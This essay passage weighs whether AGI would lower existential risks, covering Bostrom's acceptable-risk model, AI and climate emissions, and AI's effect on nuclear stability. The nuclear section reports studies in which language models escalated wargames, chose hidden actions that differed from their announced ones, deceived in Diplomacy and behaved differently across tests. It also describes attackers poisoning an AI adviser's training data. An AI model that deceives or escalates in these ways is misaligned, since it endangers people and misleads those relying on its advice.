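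Even moderate concern for the future changes the simple rule. Suppose that each person now alive values humanity's survival as much as *F* extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk becomes:

1 − (40 + *F*) / (1,400 + *F*)

This is the original 97% if *F* is zero, 49% if *F* is 1,400 years, and 9% if *F* is 14,000 years. Nobody knows the right value of *F*, but the choice matters more than most of the refinements in Bostrom's models.

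A thought experiment supports the same point without putting numbers on the future. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. The simple rule therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction like a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous. Yet it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares about the future at all should think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse.

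Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is morally acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance. Both points are fair. He defends counting only existing people as one part of a more complicated morality and doesn't claim it is the correct view, so the calculation can't settle when to build superintelligence without the other parts.

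### Waiting for medicine instead

The argument for haste also weakens if there is a reasonable chance of greatly extending life without superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, discussing Bostrom's book, argues that in that case even those who care only about people alive today should be wary of risking extinction.

Bostrom agrees that waiting for superintelligence would be less dangerous if medicine could slow aging without it. Suppose it became clear that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose each person to about as much risk of death as 9.5 years do now, because five years would pass at today's rate and 45 at a tenth of it. The wait would also allow half a century of safety research.

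If medicine only halved the death rate, the best wait would rise from about 9 years to 19 in the example with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress.

Bostrom doubts that such an improvement will come soon. New drugs need long clinical trials and then more years to reach most of the world, so he considers a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still decades away. That is reasonable, but he never estimates the probability of a breakthrough, even though he models the pace of safety research in great detail. If trials and distribution are slow, superintelligence might also take many years to save the people who are dying now, and a short delay in launching it would cause fewer deaths than the model implies.

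### The promise of AGI as a way to end an argument

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects to how people use the claim that humanity needs AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future machine will solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any sacrifice now seems justified, and other ways of solving those problems seem like a distraction.

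The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's emissions because, he said, people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The institute replies that this hides the political work needed to cut emissions and help people harmed by climate change. It adds that the promise of AGI benefits a few large companies by attracting investment to them and giving governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists.

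A convenient promise can still be true, and this criticism doesn't apply well to Bostrom, who states his assumptions and says which of them would change his answer. But the institute points out that people who promised earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem, a step that supporters of AGI often skip. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether a particular threat needs AGI, a more limited tool or a decision that people already know how to make.

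## Climate change: whether solving it requires AGI

Whether a solution requires AGI is easier to examine for climate change than for most threats, because researchers have studied what keeps emissions high and estimated how much AI could lower them. Ord thinks climate change is very unlikely to end humanity, so "solving" it here means limiting the warming and the harm it does.

In a September 2024 essay, Sam Altman looked forward to "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" and listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs to come. A month later, according to Elsayed-Ali (2025), Eric Schmidt made the remark that the AI Now Institute objects to. An interviewer had asked him whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and climate goals. ITPro reports that Schmidt said the world would miss those goals anyway, because people aren't organised to meet them, and that he would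 "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

Demis Hassabis gave a similar reason in a 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He doubted that people would act together quickly enough to solve climate change without more technology. He hoped AI would help develop fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. In July 2026 he wrote that AGI could help create new sources of clean energy and new materials, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026).

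Most of these statements are about AI in general, and "could help" is weaker than "we need it". The argument that climate change requires AGI would have to go like this:

1. People won't cut emissions fast enough with the technology they have, because they can't organise themselves to do it.
2. Much better technology would cut emissions without so much organising.
3. Only AGI could produce that technology in time.

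Therefore solving climate change requires AGI.

Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Schmidt has since gone into data centres too, and his company Bolt plans to build them on land in West Texas with easy access to natural gas and renewable energy (Fortune, 2026). His interests are a reason to check his premises, but a lot of evidence supports the first one.

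### What keeps emissions high

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the most widely used projections. According to its latest finding, reported by Evans (2026) in *IEA*, carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026) reports that emissions will stay at around 38 gigatonnes (billion tonnes, or Gt) a year until 2050 if governments keep only the policies already in force, and will fall to about 30 Gt if they also carry out those they have firmly planned.

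So Schmidt is probably right that the world will miss its goals. But a lack of inventions isn't the main reason. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) calls the problem "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". Solar panels, batteries and electric cars are spreading because they are increasingly cheaper than the alternatives. Several other things hold the transition back:

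- **Grid connections.** More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a connection, including solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA thinks new rules and better use of existing lines could let in up to 1,600 gigawatts soon, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026).
- **Money.** Investment in electrification would have to average about $800 billion a year until 2035 on a path to net zero, nearly three times the recent level, as Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023.
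- **Old equipment.** In many regions most new infrastructure is already clean, but somebody still has to retire the existing coal plants, especially in Asia.
- **Agreement.** At the UN climate talks in November 2026, countries failed to adopt a goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035.

None of these problems comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. AI can help with parts of them, for example by finding spare capacity on a power line. In one study, researchers used machine learning to compare about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and identify those that had cut emissions most. But governments may still refuse to adopt policies they know work.

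There are also gaps in knowledge. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. That estimate dates from 2021, and the IEA lowered it to about 35% in 2023 as some of those technologies reached the market. The argument for more intelligence is strongest for this share, which is still large and includes some of the hardest cuts, such as those in heavy industry and long-distance transport.

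### How much today's AI could save

The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates the savings if AI uses that already work spread widely. Better control of heating and cooling, for instance, can save a building around 10% of its energy, and better routes and driving can save vehicles 5 to 10%. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the total at 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might make in the meantime.

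Stern and colleagues got a larger figure by a different method. They looked at power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of global emissions:

1. They rated each clean technology on a five-step scale for how affordable, attractive and accessible it was.
2. They matched each combination of ratings to a market share, using the S-shaped curves that similar technologies had followed in the past.
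3. They judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035, and read off the new market share.
4. For power and vehicles, they added the savings from using equipment more efficiently.

In this calculation, AI saves 1.8 Gt a year in the power sector by raising the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. That gain has to come from wasting less of what the farms could produce, because forecasting doesn't increase the amount of wind or sunlight. AI saves another 0.5 to 0.6 Gt in vehicles, mostly through shared rides, and 0.9 to 3.0 Gt in food, depending on how much it improves the taste and price of substitutes for meat and dairy.

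The food estimate is the shakiest. At the top of the range, substitutes take 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. Leaving food out reduces the total from 3.2–5.4 Gt to about 2.3 or 2.4 Gt, much closer to the IEA's figure. The underlying data aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

The study found that AI would hardly change how quickly countries adopt solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive.

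### AI's own emissions

Hassabis said in March 2025 that AI's energy use would be "very small" compared with the savings, according to UKTN (2025). He argued that a company trains a model only once and can then run it cheaply. Schmidt had earlier said he expected AI's enormous energy needs to outweigh any efficiency gains, Business Insider reports.

The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, finds that the energy used for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. But people have moved on to tasks that use more energy, such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. The electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

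All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The update expected 950 by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and close to the 2025 report's projection. The IEA's November outlook raised this to 1,000, with AI causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Much of the power will come from fossil fuels. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 coal will supply about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and gas about 60% in the United States.

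The table compares the savings with the emissions of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The 2026 update gives the savings only in energy terms, as 13 exajoules, or about 3% of world energy consumption. If that energy is as polluting as the average, saving it avoids roughly 1 Gt of emissions.

| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions avoided | Data centres' own emissions |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | 1.4 Gt | About 0.35 Gt, or up to 0.5 Gt if AI spreads rapidly |
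| IEA, 2026 | Roughly 1 Gt | About 0.35 Gt |
| Stern and colleagues, 2025 | 3.2–5.4 Gt | 0.4–1.6 Gt |

The savings are larger in every row, but much less certain. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas in 2025 the IEA saw "no momentum" that would ensure wide use of the energy-saving applications. Without that momentum, the applications' effect in 2035 could be marginal. In 2026, Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* described the same gap.

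Neither estimate of savings counts the indirect ways AI could raise emissions, such as self-driving cars drawing passengers away from trains. The IEA's update also calculates that AI-driven economic growth could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel most or all of the 3% saving. IEA analysts writing for RiEnergia conclude that people have overstated both the fear that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it.

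### Weather, materials and fusion

AI's best-known scientific results in this area came from models built for one job.

Weather forecasting is the most widely used climate application of AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Google's FloodHub predicts floods up to five days ahead and issues alerts in more than 80 countries. IceNet, from the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, forecasts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based model. These systems mostly help people cope with a changing climate, but they can also help cut emissions, because grid operators who can predict the wind need less standby power. DeepMind found that such forecasts could raise the economic value of wind energy by 20%.

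In materials science, DeepMind's GNoME predicted more than 2 million crystal structures in 2023, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. The model estimates a crystal's energy, which indicates whether the crystal would be stable. Some of the crystals might be useful in batteries or solar cells, but turning a predicted structure into a product would take much more work. By the time DeepMind published the work, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

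Fusion is the furthest from use. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator, then let it control the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot gas. The network held the gas in several shapes. This solved one control problem, but nobody yet sells electricity from fusion. Business Standard's *AGI among most momentous periods, requires navigation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Hassabis still described AI for fusion physics as something his company and others were working on. According to Révolution Énergétique, fusion is very unlikely to matter much to the world's energy supply in the next few decades.

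These examples show that AI can be very useful to climate research without being general, but a general system might also speed up the work that follows a discovery. Suppose a new battery material takes two years to find and ten more to test, engineer and manufacture at scale. A perfect search tool would cut the total from twelve years to ten. An AGI that also halved the remaining ten years would cut it to five. This is a better argument for AGI than the promise of a single brilliant discovery, though some of those ten years are spent building factories and waiting for permits, which AGI may not speed up much.

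### Whether better technology can get around politics

Hassabis's remark about collective action suggests that AGI could help even if the main obstacles are political and financial. Governments struggle to agree on sacrifices, but people wouldn't need persuading to buy low-carbon products if AGI made them cheaper than the alternatives.

Recent history supports this. Electric cars should make up more than a quarter of new car sales in 2026. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that US federal policy has kept the transition from accelerating but hasn't stopped it. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and cut off much of the Gulf's oil, importing countries had a cheap alternative. The IEA now expects renewables to generate half of the world's electricity by 2035 if governments follow through on announced policies, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*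 (2026). But the Hormuz crisis also strengthened the case for keeping coal as a backup, as Boston 25 News' *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* reports.

Clean power has to be cheaper to displace an existing coal plant than to displace a new one. Suppose electricity costs $70 a megawatt-hour from a new coal plant and $50 from new solar panels with batteries. Nobody should build the coal plant. But an existing plant, whose owner has already paid for it, might cost only $35 a megawatt-hour to run, so the owner will keep it open. Engineers could change that by making solar and batteries 30% cheaper, or a government could charge a little over $15 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, since coal power emits about a tonne per megawatt-hour. Better technology can therefore replace some political effort, because each fall in the price of clean power reduces the charge a government has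 to impose.

That is a good defence of premise 2, but the same history counts against premise 3. Solar modules became thousands of times cheaper without AGI, through ordinary research and decades of manufacturing. Nobody has shown that the remaining technologies are fundamentally different.

AGI would also run into many of the obstacles that limit today's AI. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills, followed by problems such as scattered data and worries about security. An AGI could supply the missing skills, but it couldn't make a company share its data. Stern and his colleagues also warn, in a statement from the consultancy Systemiq, that without public policy there may be little commercial incentive to use AI for the climate.

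The evidence therefore supports using specialised AI, and making wider use of existing general-purpose models, but only as a supplement to grids, finance and policy. AGI might well speed up the one-third of the problem that still depends on immature technology, but it isn't required for the rest.

Schmidt is right that restricting AI would do little for the climate, because even with rapid growth, data centres would produce only about 1.5% of energy-related emissions. But waiting for AGI to solve climate change would allow more warming. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is that every 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At 38 Gt a year, a ten-year wait would add about 0.17°C, and an AGI that arrived then would have to find a way to remove the carbon dioxide from the air.

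## Nuclear weapons: whether AI would lower or raise the danger

A few people could start a nuclear war in minutes. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars. Geist and Lohn (2018) are more cautious in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which reports on three workshops where RAND asked AI researchers and nuclear specialists to look ahead to 2040. They say AI might reduce distrust between nuclear powers and make war less likely, provided those powers can find a stable arrangement that takes account of what AI can do. But the workshop participants agreed that AI could also seriously undermine nuclear stability.

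Ord put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. A nuclear war is much more likely than that, and any nuclear war would be a disaster.

### Fewer false alarms

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. AI could make false alarms rarer by comparing data from many sensors. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) adds that AI could make warning systems less likely to miss a real attack.

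Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a real attack each day, and the system always detects one. If it also gives a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, about 1% of its alarms are real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, leaders would face one about every 270 years instead of every three. However, each alarm would then have an even chance of being real, so an officer like Petrov would have less reason to doubt it. The improvement would still be worthwhile unless it made leaders a hundred times as likely to launch in response to a false alarm.

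Nobody can test this properly. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers would have to train the system on simulations.

### Checking treaties

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). AI could help verify compliance by searching satellite images for undeclared sites. One group at the RAND workshops imagined an AI that would monitor a treaty and rule on violations without human input.

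A country accused of cheating would find it much easier to dispute an AI's judgement that a building probably contains a missile than a neutron measurement, which experts from both countries can check for themselves. AI therefore seems more useful for choosing where to inspect than for deciding whether a country has cheated.

Countries hiding a nuclear weapons programme can use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a contest between technology for hiding a programme and technology for detecting one. It assumes that inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the programme when the two are equally advanced, so AI helps the inspectors only if it improves detection more than hiding.

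Detecting a violation also doesn't make the violator stop. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Negotiation and an enforced peace

AI could help negotiators by searching thousands of possible deals for one that both sides prefer to no agreement. The best-known evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and can break their promises. In 2022 researchers at Meta combined a language model with a planning program to build an AI that played at a human level. Payne (2026) says in *AI Arms and Influence* that research on the game shows impressive negotiating ability and a troubling tendency to deceive. But Diplomacy rewards betrayal, whereas nuclear powers have a strong common interest in avoiding war, so the game is a poor guide to how AI would negotiate a treaty.

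Geist and Lohn describe a bolder idea, in which a country gives its rival a copy of the AI that advises it on escalation. The rival could then learn which actions would provoke a war and avoid them. It could also use the copy to work out exactly how far it could safely go, or how to trick the system.

The most ambitious proposal is a lasting peace enforced by a superintelligence that could watch every weapon and stop anyone preparing to use one. Only this one of the four routes clearly requires AGI or something beyond it. There is no evidence about whether it would work, and it is hard to see how it would come about. Either every nuclear power would have to hand over control voluntarily, or one country would have to impose the system on rivals that still had nuclear weapons.

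### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear powers deter attacks by making sure some of their weapons would survive to strike back. They hide missiles in submarines and on trucks that keep moving. AI could weaken this protection by combining satellite, radar and sonar data to find the submarines and trucks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

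*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers, the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, and *I* is small enough to ignore.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Smallest prize that justifies attacking |
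|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 168 times the damage from retaliation |
| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 times |

An attacker who can destroy 95% of an enemy's launchers is still almost certain to face retaliation. Most of the danger comes from gaining the ability to destroy the last 5%, which is also the hardest part.

In RAND's modelling, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover each launcher, even with a flight time of ten minutes, because the launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could achieve the same result. AI would therefore be most threatening when combined with weapons based close to the launchers, and countries could agree to keep such weapons away. The defender could also use decoys or manipulate the data the AI receives.

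But the tracking could be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a government that believes its missiles are vulnerable may build more of them or plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack. Geist and Lohn think similar fears led Russia to develop Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to get past American defences.

Governments also replace weapons slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI helped an enemy detect these submarines in the 2030s, the navy could not quickly replace them.

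### Less time and too much trust

A leader who fears losing the country's missiles has only minutes to decide whether to launch them. One response is to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", but chose a version that would pass launch authority to officers if the leadership was out of contact. Automatic retaliation may deter an enemy from attacking the leadership first, but it removes the chance for someone like Petrov to doubt the alarm.

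Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person trusts the machine too much. The Soviets had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz link it to a 1983 scare, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

Modern AI would give better advice in many situations, but an enemy would try to mislead it. Geist and Lohn describe how an attacker could tamper with the training data, or move forces in a pattern that the system wrongly classifies as harmless. They also worry that AI's success at everyday tasks will make leaders trust it in a nuclear crisis, where it has no real experience.

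### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight imaginary countries, each controlled by a copy of the same language model, to see what the models would do. On each of 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

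All five models escalated at first and built up their militaries, even when the scenario began peacefully. But GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes, and strikes made up at most about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one strike.

Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

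At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% involved threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. A model deliberately started an all-out nuclear war only once, though accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's smaller escalations into all-out wars.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the difference. The result still suggests that a model can seem restrained in one test and behave very differently in another.

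The 95% figure is weak evidence of how likely a real war is. In Payne's game, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory, and enough territory wins, so the rules penalize concessions and may reward using a nuclear weapon. Rivera and colleagues' simulation had no such rule and produced far fewer nuclear strikes, but it also used different models, so the two results don't show that newer models are more dangerous.

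A comparison with people is more informative. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That was still a game, and Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments are more relevant to AI advisers. They are a good reason to test an adviser under time pressure, though they provide little basis for predicting what a president would do with its advice.

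### A race that could provoke an attack

Geist and Lohn paid little attention to superintelligence because they thought it would either save humanity or destroy it, leaving nuclear policy with little to do. But countries might fight over superintelligence before anyone has built it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI, made this argument in 2025:

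1. A country that controls the first superintelligence could dominate every other country. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking it or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres.
3. If every country expects this, none will dare to make a bid for dominance.

Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, rival states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The name is modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents for such sabotage, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It says the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was doing.

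Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on data centres in the United States or China would be far more dangerous and might look like the start of a larger war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A country that waits during a nuclear standoff can still retaliate later, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a country that waits while its rival builds AGI may lose that ability permanently. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat of sabotage can deter a country only if its decision-makers believe it, and there is always a chance that someone won't get the message. Decision-makers would also have to agree on how much AI progress is too much, which is harder to judge than whether a missile has been launched.

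In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call threats to sabotage rival AI projects "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* justifies them as self-defence. It also argues that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends. That argument supports the prediction that countries will be tempted to sabotage each other, but it doesn't show that the result will be stable.

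More recent proposals from RAND researchers try to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for countries to make their AI industries more resilient, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces during the Cold War. A country that expects to survive being second has less reason to attack whoever is first. That seems a safer basis for stability than threats, although it won't reassure anyone who believes the first superintelligence will be unbeatable.

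### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

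Other countries want firmer commitments. OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to back human supervision of nuclear decisions. Such resolutions aren't binding. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

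These promises deal with the least likely danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. A president who has ten minutes to act on warnings and advice from AI is still formally in control. The promises also don't prevent countries from using AI to find submarines. Inspectors who can count missiles would struggle to prove how much a government relies on software.

### How the danger depends on the transition

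The harmful effects of AI will probably arrive before most of the helpful ones. A country can develop missile tracking alone and in secret, and can frighten its rivals even if the system doesn't work. But treaties and shared advisers require rivals to cooperate. Each country can improve its early warning without such cooperation, but Geist and Lohn think even this might encourage an aggressor to take more risks.

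The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI made something new possible, when people were most likely to misjudge it. Suppose AI triples the yearly risk of nuclear war for ten years, then permanently cuts it to half its original level. The ten bad years add as much risk as 20 ordinary years, and each later year removes half an ordinary year's risk, so the benefits would take another 40 years to make up for the transition. If AI instead doubled the risk for two years, the benefits would take four years to make up for it.

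AI seems more likely to raise the danger of nuclear war than to lower it over the next decade or so, especially if countries race to build superintelligence. It could lower the danger in the long run if nuclear powers remain able to retaliate and none of them fears sudden defeat. Governments can work on both conditions without AGI. For example, a country that keeps its submarines safe can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.
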